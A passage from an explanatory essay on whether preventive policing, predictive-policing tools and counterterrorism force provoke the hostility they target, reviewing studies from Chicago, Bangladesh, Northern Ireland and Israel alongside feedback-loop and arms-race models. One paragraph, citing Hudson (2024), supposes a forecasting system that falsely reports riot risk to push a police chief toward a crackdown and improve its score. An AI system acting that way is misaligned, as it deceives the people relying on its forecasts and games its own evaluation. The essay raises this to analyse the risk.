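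The study measured schooling and income as outcomes and only adjusted for offending, so it does not directly test whether stops lead to crime. Its results could still matter to the loop. In the experiments that Sherman helped to run, arrest seemed to make unemployed men more violent, and early arrests may leave more adults unemployed if they reduce schooling and wages. The order of events is uncertain here too, because the survey recorded whether someone had been arrested at any time between 1997 and 2017 and averaged income over the same years. Some of the low earnings therefore came before the arrest. Del Toro and Roman warn against reading their results as cause and effect.

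*Does Contact with the Justice System Deter or Promote Future Delinquency?* (Motz and colleagues, 2020) measured offending among British twins. Teenagers who had spent a night in jail, received a court order for antisocial behaviour or acquired an official record became more delinquent than the researchers expected from the twin comparison. Identical twins share their genes and most of their upbringing, so comparing them rules out more alternative explanations than comparing ordinary siblings does. But most of these teenagers had presumably done something to get into trouble, so the study is about punishment and can only suggest what happens to someone the police stop by mistake.

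Taken at face value, the policing studies indicate that stops probably deter onlookers and probably harm some of the people stopped. Even if stops work, they may not be the best option. Petersen and his colleagues also compare them with policing that concentrates on the worst streets or on solving particular problems. Earlier reviews found that these methods reduced crime more, often with no sign of the same harm to individuals, and the evidence for them came from better studies.

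### Chicago's list

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department piloted a program closer to the imaginary screening test described earlier. Its Strategic Subject List used records of past arrests and of people arrested together to estimate who was most likely to be involved in gun violence. The department gave the list of 426 people to local commanders, who were largely free to decide what to do with it.

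In *Predictions Put into Practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) of the RAND Corporation evaluated the pilot by matching people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city's homicide trend did not change.

The evaluators suggested that detectives with an unsolved shooting may have gone through the list looking for suspects. Being listed would then have raised a person's chance of arrest without changing their behaviour. Arrest records alone are not enough to rule out the other explanations, that the list correctly identified future gunmen or that it turned people into gunmen. The matching is also a weakness, because the comparison is fair only if the researchers could measure everything that put a person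 on the list.

Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year were on the list. In a city of about 2.7 million, people on the list were nearly 50 times as likely to be killed as other residents, but more than 99% of them were not killed.

*Heat Listed* (Stroud, 2021), an article in The Verge, tells the story of Robert McDaniel, who was on the list but had no record of violence. In 2013, police officers and a social worker came to his home and told him that he was likely to be involved in a shooting, though they could not say whether he would be the shooter or the victim. McDaniel says that neighbours who saw the visit decided he was an informer, and that people later shot him on two occasions because of it. If he is right, the warning helped bring about the violence it predicted by making other people hostile to him. A study that looked only for anger among the people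 on the list would miss this.

The department scored almost 400,000 people with later versions of the model, then stopped using it in November 2019. In a review published the next year, the city's inspector general criticised the reliability of the scores, the training of the officers who used them, and the fact that the scores could count arrests that never led to a conviction.

### Bangladesh in July 2024

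In 2024, students in Bangladesh protested against a quota system for government jobs. On 16 July, police shot and killed Abu Sayeed, an unarmed student, and a video of his death circulated online. Within three weeks, the protests had spread across the country and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, had fled. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (Siddiqui and Roy, 2025) tests whether killings drove the protests.

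They counted protests and deaths each day in the country's eight divisions. Their main model compares divisions on the same day and accounts for some divisions always having more protests. This removes the effects of anything that affected the whole country at once, such as a speech by the prime minister or an internet shutdown. Deaths in a division were associated with more protests there the next day, with a coefficient of 0.2221.

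The model uses the square roots of the numbers of protests and deaths. Suppose a division would otherwise have nine protests tomorrow, but four people die there today. The square root of nine is 3 and the square root of four is 2, so the model predicts 3 + 0.2221 × 2, or about 3.44. Squaring that gives roughly 12 protests instead of nine.

Siddiqui and Roy split the period at 16 July and found no significant effect of deaths before that date but a clear effect afterwards. They conclude that the video of Abu Sayeed's death was a "moral shock" that triggered the backlash. They found a weaker result when they split the period at 19 July, when the killing was at its worst, and take this as a sign that images mattered more than the number of deaths.

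The figures support a weaker conclusion than this. The data include deaths from every kind of political violence, and the first widely publicised killing of a protester took place on 16 July itself. Earlier deaths were therefore mostly unconnected with the police's treatment of protesters, so it is unsurprising that nobody protested about them. The estimates for the two dates are also too uncertain to conclude much from the gap between them, and splitting the data at either date gives nearly the same effect for the later period, about 0.25.

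Other models gave different results. One that pooled all the divisions found that local deaths increased protest, while another found no significant effect of local deaths and fewer protests in a division when people had died elsewhere. Siddiqui and Roy have good reasons to prefer their main model, but it uses only eight divisions, so its estimates are probably less certain than they appear. It also excludes changes that affected the whole country at once, which may have been the largest reaction. People all over Bangladesh watched the video, and a comparison between divisions cannot detect anger they all shared. To look for a national reaction, the researchers used daily totals for the whole country, covering about two months, and found that an unexpected rise in deaths was followed by more protest the next day.

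Based on the study, the killings probably brought more people onto the streets than they kept at home. We cannot tell from one uprising whether the same killings would have had this effect without the video, or under a government with firmer support in the army.

### Who the force falls on

Researchers can learn little about selective and indiscriminate action by comparing Chechnya with Vietnam, because the two wars differed in so many other ways. Studies that compare the two kinds of action within a single conflict are more useful.

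Gill, Piazza and Horgan (2016), in *Counterterrorism Killings and Provisional IRA Bombings, 1970-1998*, separated incidents in which the security forces killed only IRA members from those in which they also killed civilians. Killing only IRA members had little or no effect on the number of later bombings. Killing civilians as well led to more bombings, and the IRA became more likely to target civilians. The killings did not happen at random, so other events may explain part of the difference.

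The study's findings do not fit well with the results for Gibraltar and Loughgall. Soldiers at Gibraltar killed only IRA members, yet LaFree and his colleagues found more attacks afterwards. At Loughgall soldiers killed a passing motorist as well as IRA members, and attacks did not clearly change. The three people killed at Gibraltar were unarmed, while the IRA men at Loughgall were in the middle of an attack. This difference may have mattered more to Catholics in Northern Ireland than whether a civilian had died, but two incidents are too few to be confident of that.

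*Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) examines how Israel's demolition of Palestinian houses affected suicide attacks. During the uprising that began in 2000, the army demolished some houses because a suicide bomber or an organiser of attacks had lived there. It demolished others because of their location, regardless of what the owners had done. The researchers compared districts and months with different numbers of each kind of demolition. A typical increase in punitive demolitions cut the number of suicide attackers from a district by about 12%, while a typical increase in location-based demolitions raised it by about 49%. Curfews, which also affect people regardless of what they have done, raised it too.

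This is the strongest field evidence that selectiveness matters, because the army, the population and the tool were the same in both cases. But the deterrent effect was small and faded quickly. The punitive demolitions were also only loosely selective, since the bomber was usually dead and the relatives who lost their home might have known nothing of the plan. These families differed from the others in that anyone could see why the army had come to their house and not to the one next door.

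That may be why naming individuals did so little to prevent a backlash against internment. The British government had a name for every person it detained in 1971, but it chose many of them from old files, and their neighbours could see that staying out of the IRA had not kept these people from being detained. Research by the sociologist Ruud Koopmans on the German far right in the early 1990s is consistent with this. As Siddiqui and Roy summarise it, police intervention on the street tended to escalate protest, particularly when it was inconsistent, while participation fell in response to bans and to trials, which have to establish what somebody did.

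The field studies support a narrower claim than the usual advice to be selective. Force is less likely to provoke people when it responds to something the target has done and onlookers can tell that it does. Force against a district, or against named people the authorities chose by guesswork, provokes people more often, though the Chechen shelling and the fall in crime around police stops show that it can also reduce the violence or crime it was aimed at. This is discouraging for preventive action, which targets people before they have done any harm, because the evidence for selective force comes almost entirely from cases where the targets had already done harm.

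## Whether observers can tell provoked hostility from hostility that was there before

Researchers can study backlash years later by comparing places or groups. A police officer or intelligence analyst usually has one suspect who has begun to resist, and must decide soon whether the suspect meant harm all along. Resistance can be evidence of prior hostility, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often people who meant no harm resist the same treatment.

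### What resistance is worth as evidence

Suppose the police flag a man who has a 1% chance of intending harm. They restrict his movements, and he responds by missing appointments and shouting at the officers who check on him. An assessor could revise the 1% estimate using either of two sets of rates.

| Whose behaviour the rates describe | Hostile people who resist | Harmless people who resist | Revised chance that he means harm |
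|---|---|---|---|
| People the police left alone | 60% | 2% | 23% |
| People the police restricted | 70% | 30% | 2.3% |

The last column comes from considering 1,000 people like him, of whom 10 are hostile. If the police left them alone, 6 of the hostile people and about 20 of the harmless ones would still defy officials, so about 23% of those who resisted would be hostile. If the police restricted all 1,000, 7 hostile people and 297 harmless ones would resist, so only 2.3% of those who resisted would be hostile.

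The police did restrict this man, so the lower figure is correct. An assessor who uses the rates for people the police left alone will judge him ten times as dangerous as the evidence warrants, solely because those rates ignore what the police did. The assessor could make this mistake without disliking the man or misjudging anything he did.

The error grows if the police respond with a tighter restriction and the man resists again. An assessor who applies the wrong rates a second time will be 90% sure that he means harm. With the right rates, the probability is about 5%, and even that is probably too high, because a man who resented the first restriction is likely to resent the second whether or not he means harm.

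If he complies, the two sets of rates give almost the same answer, about 0.4%. The wrong rates therefore inflate the estimates for people who resist but barely lower them for people who comply. Designators can check for this error because restricting 1,000 people cannot change what they intended beforehand, so the average estimate of prior hostility should stay at 1%. With the wrong rates, it rises to about 7%. If a police force's estimates of prior hostility go up on average after every new measure, and it has no other new evidence, it is probably mistaking hostility it provoked for hostility that was there before.

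The 2.3% covers only the people who were hostile before the restriction. Some of the 297 resisters who were harmless then may now mean harm. If 5% of them do, that adds about 15 people and brings the dangerous share to roughly 7% of all resisters. Officers who need to protect someone tonight should use the 7%, but those deciding whether to keep the restriction should pay more attention to the 15 people it has made hostile.

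The right rates are also hard to find. To learn how often harmless people resist a restriction, someone has to restrict many people and later find out which of them were harmless. The officials who read the loyalty questionnaires in 1943 had no figures for how loyal people would answer such questions inside a camp.

### Records that grow when nobody reacts

A police force can also convince itself that a district is getting worse when nobody there has reacted to the policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how this happens in a model with one officer and two districts.

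1. An urn contains red balls for district A and black balls for district B, in proportion to the crimes already on record.
2. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district.
3. If she sees a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

If the districts have the same crime rate, the mix of balls settles at a random level that depends on how many of each colour the urn held at the start, so the officer never learns that the districts are alike. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, she ends up patrolling only B. When half the balls in the urn are black, the colour for B, about 52% of the new ones are black. When 90% are black, about 91% of the new ones are. B's share of the new balls is always slightly higher than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps rising towards 100%.

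Residents' crime reports reduce the problem, because they reach the police wherever the officer is, but they do not remove it. Suppose two districts have crime rates of 10% and 30%, and the force gives equal weight to reported crimes and crimes its officer discovers. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, the quieter district should get 25% of the patrols but gets about 18%.

They also ran the model on drug crime data from Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use based on public health data as the true rates. Of the two districts with the most recorded crime, the busier one should have received 57% of the patrols. When the model used only crimes that officers discovered, that district received all of them.

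Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding records from each district in proportion to how often the police go there. Suppose an officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and sees a crime on one day in ten in both. She records 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the force discards 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, it keeps 9 from each, which correctly reflects the districts' equal crime rates. When the researchers filtered the input to a simulated version of PredPol, a commercial crime prediction program, in this way, its predictions fluctuated around the right ratio, though they remained noisy. The correction assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in every district, and the researchers warn that it may fail otherwise.

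Correcting the records removes this detection artefact, but not the effect of provoked hostility. Suppose heavy patrols had angered people in A so much that the officer saw an incident on 15% of her visits there. After the correction, A would have 13.5 records and B would have 9. District A would look 50% more dangerous than B, and by then it would be, but the records would not show that the patrols had caused the difference.

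A survey of residents about crimes they have suffered does not depend on where the police patrol. If police records climb while the survey shows no change, the police are probably recording more of the crime that was already happening. If the survey also shows an increase, the force still has to find out whether its patrols caused it.

### Why a provocative policy makes its forecasts look good

Computer scientists use the term "outcome performativity" for cases where a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then help them. If the help works, the prediction is wrong. A bank can instead help make its prediction come true by charging a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which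 makes him more likely to default. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call predictions like the school's self-negating and those like the bank's self-fulfilling.

Preventive action can work either way. The flags look like false alarms if it restrains people, and well founded if it provokes them.

Accuracy scores can therefore mislead a designator about whether its policy works. A common one is the AUC, the chance that a forecasting tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who turned violent than to one who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a force flags 100 of 1,000 people and acts against all 100.

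| Effect of the action | Violent people among the 100 flagged | Violent people among the other 900 | Total | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 28 | 0.63 |
| It restrains people | 5 | 18 | 23 | 0.56 |
| It provokes people | 20 | 18 | 38 | 0.72 |

The tool's forecasts are most accurate under the policy that makes ten more people violent, and least accurate under the policy that prevents five attacks. A manager who judged the programme by this accuracy would expand it in the first case and might cancel it in the second.

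van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved a general version of this for medicine. In their simplified setting, doctors used to treat nobody and now treat only patients the tool considers high-risk. If the tool's AUC rises after doctors start using it, the treatment has done harm, and if the AUC falls, the treatment has helped. The rule reverses if doctors used to treat everyone. A police force that had been searching a whole district, and now searched only the people it flagged, should therefore welcome a rise in the AUC, because it would mean that the people left alone had become less violent.

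van Amsterdam and colleagues think doctors seldom use a treatment that harms everyone who receives it, since most treatments have to pass a trial first. Watch lists and preventive detention rarely face any such test, so the harmful case is harder to dismiss for them. The researchers also considered calibration, which means that of the people a tool gives a 10% risk, about 10% go on to have the outcome. They proved that a tool that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it has made no difference to patients. If a security agency says its forecasts were just as reliable after it began acting on them as before, it may be admitting that its action achieved nothing.

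According to Fybish and Susnjak, retraining a tool on the new outcomes makes the problem worse. In a self-fulfilling loop, the tool learns to overestimate the risk from people like those it has already flagged, whereas in a self-negating loop, it learns to underestimate the risk from people who would be dangerous if the authorities stopped intervening.

A forecasting system could even gain by encouraging the harmful policy. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example that is easily adapted to policing. Suppose the chance of a riot is 50% if a police chief sends light patrols and 75% if he orders a crackdown. The system can expect a better score under the crackdown because the outcome is easier to predict. If it falsely reports that light patrols carry an 80% risk, the chief will choose the crackdown and its expected score will improve. This could happen if developers select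 systems by how well their forecasts turn out after people act on them. Hudson's remedy is to score two systems against each other, so that neither gains from making the outcome easier for both to predict. He tested it only in a toy environment.

### Assigning the flag by chance

Collecting more of the same kind of data will often not show whether hostility was provoked or already there, because of the selection effect described earlier. If a police force flags every man under 25 with two arrests, it has no unflagged men with the same histories to compare them with. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved that the effect of a prediction cannot be identified in general when the prediction follows from people's traits by a fixed rule.

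Researchers can identify hostility that a prediction provoked if chance played some part in the predictions, if the prediction model is much more intricate than the real link between people's traits and what they do, or if the predictions come in coarse categories, so that very similar people fall on either side of a line. The letter grades that helped decide which Vietnamese hamlets the Americans bombed divided similar hamlets in this way. In all three situations, someone must have recorded the predictions at the time, so a police file that contains a man's assault but not his earlier risk score is little help.

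Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that randomly assigns each person one of two predictions and then compares the two groups' outcomes. As in the noise-weapon experiment, random assignment rules out prior hostility as the cause of any clear difference.

They also estimate how many people the test needs. Let α₀ be the share of people who have the outcome after one prediction and α₁ the share after the other. The number needed in each group, at the usual 5% level of significance, is

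N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

The table applies the formula to preventive action.

| Outcome | Rate if left alone | Rate if restricted | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance, as in the worked example | 2.6% | 30.4% | about 14 |
| Violence that doubles | 1% | 2% | about 1,100 |
| Violence that rises by a tenth | 1% | 1.1% | about 80,000 |
| Very rare violence that doubles | 0.01% | 0.02% | about 115,000 |

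Even with the number of people the formula gives, a test would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly twice as many people. A designator could learn from relatively few people how much ordinary resistance its restrictions cause, which is what an assessor needs to know to avoid the tenfold error. But it may be impossible to learn whether restrictions cause terrorism, because no agency flags enough people. Gower-Winter and Krempl call such cases "regions of indistinguishability".

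The researchers' one trial on real data illustrates the difficulty. A fashion website had placed some of its recommended items on the page at random, and they tested whether an item's position affected clicks. In the data for men, position had a very small effect. Clicks were rare, and even with samples of 100,000 the test detected the effect only about half the time.

The simple version of the test can also miss effects that cancel out. If a restriction keeps 30 hostile people from violence and provokes 30 harmless ones into it, the restricted and unrestricted groups will end up equally violent and the test will find no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that a positive result shows that predictions matter, but that a negative result does not rule this out. This is a serious limitation for testing the conditional view.

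### Leaving some flagged people alone

A literal coin toss would mean treating some people as threats with no evidence against them. A more acceptable design starts with people the police have already flagged and withholds action from some of them at random. In medicine, researchers can create a similar "hold-out" group of high-risk patients whose doctors do not follow the recommendations of a risk-prediction tool. Fybish and Susnjak warn that this raises ethical problems that researchers need to settle beforehand.

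If the police used the imaginary screening test described earlier and left alone a random tenth of the people it flagged, about nine of the 90 planners would be among them. If one of the nine killed somebody, the police would have to tell the victim's family that they had suspected the killer and had chosen at random to do nothing. But acting against everyone flagged would also be an experiment on the 9,999 harmless people, and without a group left alone for comparison, nobody could learn from it whether the action had provoked hostility.

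The objection is much weaker when the police cannot act against everyone. If a force has flagged 500 people, can visit only 200, and has no good way to rank them, choosing the 200 by lot protects as many people as choosing them arbitrarily. The force could also visit everyone but start with a random half, and compare the two halves before visiting the rest. Such comparisons are easier to defend for home visits or extra questioning than for detention, and for suspected vandals than for suspected bombers. So those who designate threats can gather good evidence about mild measures and small harms, but the harshest measures remain largely untested.

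Choosing people by lot does not solve every practical problem either:

- An early comparison could miss delayed retaliation, as Lyall's study of Chechnya may have done.
- Closer watching of the restricted people could produce a detection artefact inside the experiment, unless somebody who does not know whom the police restricted measures the outcome.
- Incapacitation can hide provocation while a restriction lasts, so researchers would have to keep following people after it ended.
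- Relatives and friends may react too. If the police restrict one brother and leave the other alone, both may become angry, and the comparison will understate the harm.

### Repression that stays out of the records

Experiments of this kind are rare, so most estimates of backlash depend on records of what governments did. Governments hide some of their actions. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, argue that visible repression and total repression can move in opposite directions, because a government that can hide its actions more easily will do more in secret and less in public.

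If newspapers report 100 beatings of activists one year and 50 the next, while protests rise from 10 to 15, a researcher might conclude that leniency encourages protest. But if the police also secretly detained 20 people in the first year and 150 in the second, total repression rose along with protests, from 120 cases to 200, and the increase in protests could be a backlash.

Titova and colleagues looked for this pattern under Brazil's military government between 1964 and 1979. They measured hidden repression by the political killings that a truth commission documented decades later, and open repression by the share of submitted books that censors banned. The correlation between the two was −0.45, so years when censors banned a larger share of books tended to have fewer killings. This is weak evidence because it covers so few years, and banning a book is very different from killing an activist.

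How much unreported repression distorts a backlash study depends on whose reaction the study measures. Strangers cannot be outraged by a detention they never hear about, so visible repression may be the right measure for a study of the general public. The detainee's family does know, so a study of their reaction needs to include unreported cases. Shelling and bombing are hard to conceal from the people being attacked, so the studies of Chechnya and Vietnam are less vulnerable to missing cases than studies that count arrests or beatings from news reports.

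Records also leave out people who never protested because they were afraid to. A country with few arrests may be free, or its people may be too afraid to organise. Titova and colleagues propose an index that tries to correct for both fear and concealed repression. They estimate it from visible repression and surveys of how people regard the opposition before and after seeing activists repressed. For Russia between 2020 and 2025, standard measures show repression rising, but their index stays close to its maximum throughout. They suggest the government may have hidden more of its repression in the earlier years.

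The index depends heavily on the assumption that activists would nearly always organise if they had nothing to fear. It also automatically gives the highest possible score to any month with no visible repression, so it cannot distinguish a government that hides all its repression from one that uses none. The Russian survey data come from a polling firm with connections to the government.

Secrecy can mislead officials as well as researchers. Police in the United States and Japan have secretly watched potential dissidents, and the public found out only when classified documents leaked. An analyst in another agency may see that a man has changed his phone, stopped talking to neighbours and started taking a different route home each day, but not know that the police have been following him for months. The analyst will therefore judge the man by the rates for people whom the police have left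 alone.

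## When the loop grows and when it dies out

Preventive action can provoke people without starting a self-sustaining loop. If each action leads to fewer than one new suspect on average, the reactions fade, but if it leads to more than one, the list of suspects grows until something else stops it. Critics and defenders of preventive action can therefore agree that it provokes some people but disagree about how much this matters.

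### Counting new suspects

The growth ratio is the average number of new designations that one preventive action leads to. It is the product of three numbers: how many people suffer or witness the action, what share of them become visibly resistant, and what share of those resisters the designator then flags. The following figures are illustrative and assume that the designator acts once against everyone it flags.

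Suppose each police raid affects 20 people, 10% of them begin to resist the police openly, and the police flag 40% of the resisters. The growth ratio is 20 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the police lower their threshold and flag 60% of the resisters, the ratio rises to 1.2.

| Round | New designations at a ratio of 0.8 | New designations at a ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 120 |
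| 2 | 64 | 144 |
| 5 | 33 | 249 |
| 10 | 11 | 619 |
| Total so far | 457 | 3,215 |

At 0.8 the loop dies out, but the total approaches 500, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. So 400 of the 500 are on the list only because the police acted against someone else. At 1.2 each round is a fifth larger than the last, and the tenth is about six times the first batch. The residents are the same in both columns. The police might lower the threshold without noticing, because an assessor who judges restricted people by the rates for people left alone will find more of them alarming.

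Small differences in the ratio matter most when it is close to one. At 0.9 the total is ten times the first batch, and at 0.95 it is twenty times. A police force could hardly tell in advance whether its ratio was above or below one. After a first batch of 100, a ratio of 0.9 would lead on average to 90 new designations in the next round and a ratio of 1.1 to 110, but chance could easily move either figure by ten.

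The ratio is based on designations, and most of the people designated may have done no more than swear at an officer. If the 500 raids produce 1,000 resisters and the police flag 400 of them, the ratio is 0.8. If 5% of resisters, flagged or not, come to mean harm, the raids have created 50 dangerous people, 30 of whom are not on the list.

No loop can grow forever, because the police run out of new people to flag. In a closed district of 10,000 people, where each raid affects 20 residents at random and the police flag nobody twice, a loop that starts with a ratio of 1.2 stops after they have flagged about 3,500. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to work out how far a disease will spread. The loop would probably stop sooner in a real district, since friends of one suspect are often friends of the next. But a single action can reach far more than 20 people. Millions of Bangladeshis could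 see the video of Abu Sayeed's death, and an event like that can revive a loop that was dying out.

### What each view assumes

The three views differ over every part of the ratio.

| View | People affected by each action | Share who become resistant | Share of resisters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | Many, because relatives and neighbours feel attacked too | Large | Large, because officials treat protest as proof |
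| Deterrence | Many, but most learn to stay out of trouble | Small, and mostly people who were hostile already | Large, and usually correct |
| Conditional | Few if the action is selective, many if it is not | Depends on whether people think it fair and whether staying out keeps them safe | Depends on the designator's threshold |

A growing list is consistent with both views. If police arrest one real plotter and find the names of two accomplices on his phone, their growth ratio is above one even though they have provoked nobody. On the deterrence view, their list will stop growing once they have found the whole network, whereas on the spiral view it can keep growing until they have reached most of the people who might resent them. If a list keeps growing long after it has passed any plausible number of plotters, the designator is probably provoking people or producing a detection artefact.

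### Richardson's arms race

The best-known mathematical model of a spiral comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. He let x and y stand for the armaments of two countries and described how fast each changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own weapons restrains it. The terms g and h are standing grievances that would make each country arm even if the other had no weapons. The arms race settles at a stable level if ab is greater than kl, and grows without limit if ab is smaller.

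This condition is another version of the growth ratio. If the second country adds 100 tanks, the first eventually adds 100 × k/a in reply, and the second then adds l/b tanks for each of those. Each full exchange therefore multiplies the original increase by kl/ab. If k/a is 0.8 and l/b is 0.9, the product is 0.72, so the second country adds another 72 tanks, then 52, and so on, for a total of about 357 including the first 100. If both ratios are 1.1, the product is 1.21 and each increase is 21% larger than the last.

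In these terms, the spiral view is that k and l are large, and the deterrence view is that at least one country has a large grievance. A country with a large grievance and weak reactions will arm heavily without any spiral. The same large k and l that would drive an arms race upwards can instead lead to disarmament if g and h are negative, meaning that the countries bear each other goodwill, and both start with few weapons.

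Richardson found that the military spending of the two European alliances before 1914 rose roughly as it would in an unstable arms race, but he had only a handful of yearly figures, which many other models would fit equally well. He also said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations fit a government and its suspects less well than two countries, because suspects seldom burden a powerful government enough to make it ease off. When the burden is that light, even weak reactions can be enough to keep hostility growing.

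### More hostile and less dangerous

So far the model counts suspects but leaves out what they can do. Detention can leave one man angrier but less dangerous, as supporters of the deterrence view point out, and the same can happen to a whole population over many rounds of preventive action.

Suppose each round increases the number of hostile people by 20% and cuts each person's capacity for harm by 30%. The total danger then changes by a factor of 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 per round. After ten rounds there are about six times as many hostile people, but the danger has fallen by about 83%. If each round cuts capacity by only 10%, the danger grows by 8% per round and more than doubles after ten. To keep the danger from growing, the designator must remove at least a sixth of each person's remaining capacity every round.

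A strong state may manage this by confiscating weapons, reading messages and detaining organisers. The loop could then end in total control with no violence. Officials would credit their measures with the peace, and they might be right. But if they restored people's original capacity, the danger would be six times what it was before the first round. Each round therefore makes the controls harder to lift, even for a government that regrets them. A weak state, by contrast, can provoke people without being able to disarm them.

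This difference between hostility and capacity helps explain evidence from the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising against Israel that began in 2000. *The Shape of Things to Come?* (Jaeger and Paserman, 2009) examines what followed Israel's targeted killings of Palestinian militants. Palestinians killed about 1.1 fewer Israelis in the week after each successful targeted killing. Greater Israeli vigilance does not seem to explain the whole fall, because the largest drop was in attacks launched from the district where the killing took place. But the effect was brief, and the paper found no clear relationship between targeted killings and Israeli deaths over periods of up to twelve weeks.

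By contrast, a month with one targeted killing was followed by about 1.1 more attempted suicide attacks, including those that killed no Israelis, than a month with none. The increase peaked at about two extra attacks after a month with three killings. By the paper's equation, the increase would disappear at about six killings in a month, and Israel almost never carried out that many. The killings may therefore have made Palestinian groups more eager to attack, while leaving them less able to do so for a week or so.

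The evidence on attempts is weaker than the evidence on deaths. It rests on 43 months of data, the later downturn is statistically uncertain, and a weekly analysis found no clear effect on attempts. A second measure, from the Israeli army, gave a similar curve, but it included attacks the army had prevented. It jumped when Israel launched a large offensive in the West Bank, which suggests that part of the rise came from better intelligence revealing more plots rather than from an increase in attempts.

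Jaeger and Paserman also tested the claim that Israelis and Palestinians were in an unending cycle of assassinations and bombings. Israel killed more Palestinians after a fatal suicide attack, but they found no systematic increase in Israeli deaths after Israel's targeted killings. A loop of deaths requires each side to react to the other's killings. In Richardson's terms, if either k or l is close to zero, their product is too, and the race cannot escalate without limit, however strongly the other side reacts.

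### Killings, arrests and the terror stock

*What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?* (Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues, 2005) came closer to estimating a growth ratio. It assumes that the rate of attacks depends on the "terror stock", the number of people available to plan and carry out suicide bombings. Israeli killings and arrests remove people from the stock and recruitment adds them, so an action enlarges the stock if it draws in more people than it removes. For example, if a group has 50 such people and a killing removes one but draws in three, the stock grows to 52, whereas if an arrest removes one and draws in nobody, it falls to 49.

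They fitted the model to three years of data, during which suicide bombings rose until March 2002 and then fell steeply until the end of 2003. Targeted killings appeared to attract enough recruits to increase the rate of bombings, and preventive arrests seemed more responsible than the killings for the decline. *Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel*, a 2006 follow-up, reached similar results with a different family of models.

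Unexpectedly, recruitment was associated with the deaths of suspected terrorists but not with the deaths of Palestinian civilians. This is the reverse of what Gill and colleagues found in Northern Ireland. The Israeli result also counts against the claim that force provokes less hostility when it is used against people for what they have done. Militant groups may be more willing to avenge their own members than to avenge other people, but that would not explain why the IRA behaved differently.

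The main weakness of the model is that nobody can count the stock. In *Making the Case*, a thesis for the American navy's postgraduate school, Boyden, Menard and Ramirez (2009) point out that the bombings after a killing may have come from existing members rather than new recruits. They also object that Israel was building a barrier around the West Bank and tightening economic sanctions in the same years, so killings and arrests were not the only changes. They nevertheless concluded from their own analysis that targeted killing had not been effective.

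Kirchofer (2016), in *Targeted Killings and Compellence*, objects that a larger stock of militants does not necessarily produce more attacks, because groups decide when to fight. Hamas, the Islamist group behind many of the bombings, later carried out far fewer attacks even though its membership had not shrunk. Kirchofer thinks threats to its political leaders changed its decisions. In June 2003 Israel tried to kill one such leader, Abdel Aziz Rantisi. Hamas soon agreed to a ceasefire and carried out no attacks in July. In August Israel killed Ismail Abu Shenab, who had been involved in the ceasefire talks, and violence rose rapidly. Hamas attacks fell sharply after Israel killed two of its most important leaders in 2004, but Kirchofer accepts that nobody can prove the killings caused this.

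*Do Targeted Assassinations Work?* (Hafez and Hatfield, 2006) found that targeted killings neither raised nor lowered Palestinian violence. Because studies of the same conflict disagree, the claim that killings had a growth ratio above one is plausible but unproven. The evidence that arrests reduced bombings is somewhat more consistent, though it comes from closely related models.

The follow-up study also found limited evidence that better interception can slow the loop. Israel seemed more likely to intercept a bomber when it expected more attacks, perhaps because it was more alert. Suppose it intercepts half of the bombers when there are 10 attempts a month and 80% when there are 40. Attempts quadruple, but successful attacks rise only from 5 to 8 a month. If interception keeps improving, successful attacks could level off while hostility continues to grow.

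### Fire and water

Caulkins, Grass and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing counter-terror operations*, modelled when a government should use measures that provoke terrorist recruitment, which they called "fire", and measures that do not, which they called "water". They used optimal control theory, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions over time. In their model, it is best to use water at almost any time, but it can be best to avoid fire when the number of terrorists is below a certain threshold.

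A simpler example shows why the threshold might exist. Imagine that a large raid removes 10% of the terrorists in a region but angers three other people enough to join them. If there are 100 terrorists, the raid removes ten and adds three. If there are 20, it removes two and adds three. Below 30 terrorists, each raid increases their number. The growth ratio therefore depends on how many terrorists there are, because a raid catches fewer when the group is small but angers just as many bystanders.

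Caulkins and colleagues generally found two possible long-run outcomes, one with almost no terrorists and one with many, and two governments that both chose the best available policy could end up with different ones. The researchers had to solve the model numerically with assumed values, so they cannot say where the threshold between the outcomes lies for any real government. A government would also need to know roughly how many terrorists it faced, which it seldom does. Even so, the result is a problem for officials who want to use harsh measures before a threat has grown, because if those measures provoke people, the worst time to use them may be while the threat is small.

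### Why cycles of conflict end

Most conflicts between groups end eventually, even when both sides seem trapped. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) explains this with a model in which a spiral of conflict destroys the evidence that keeps it going.

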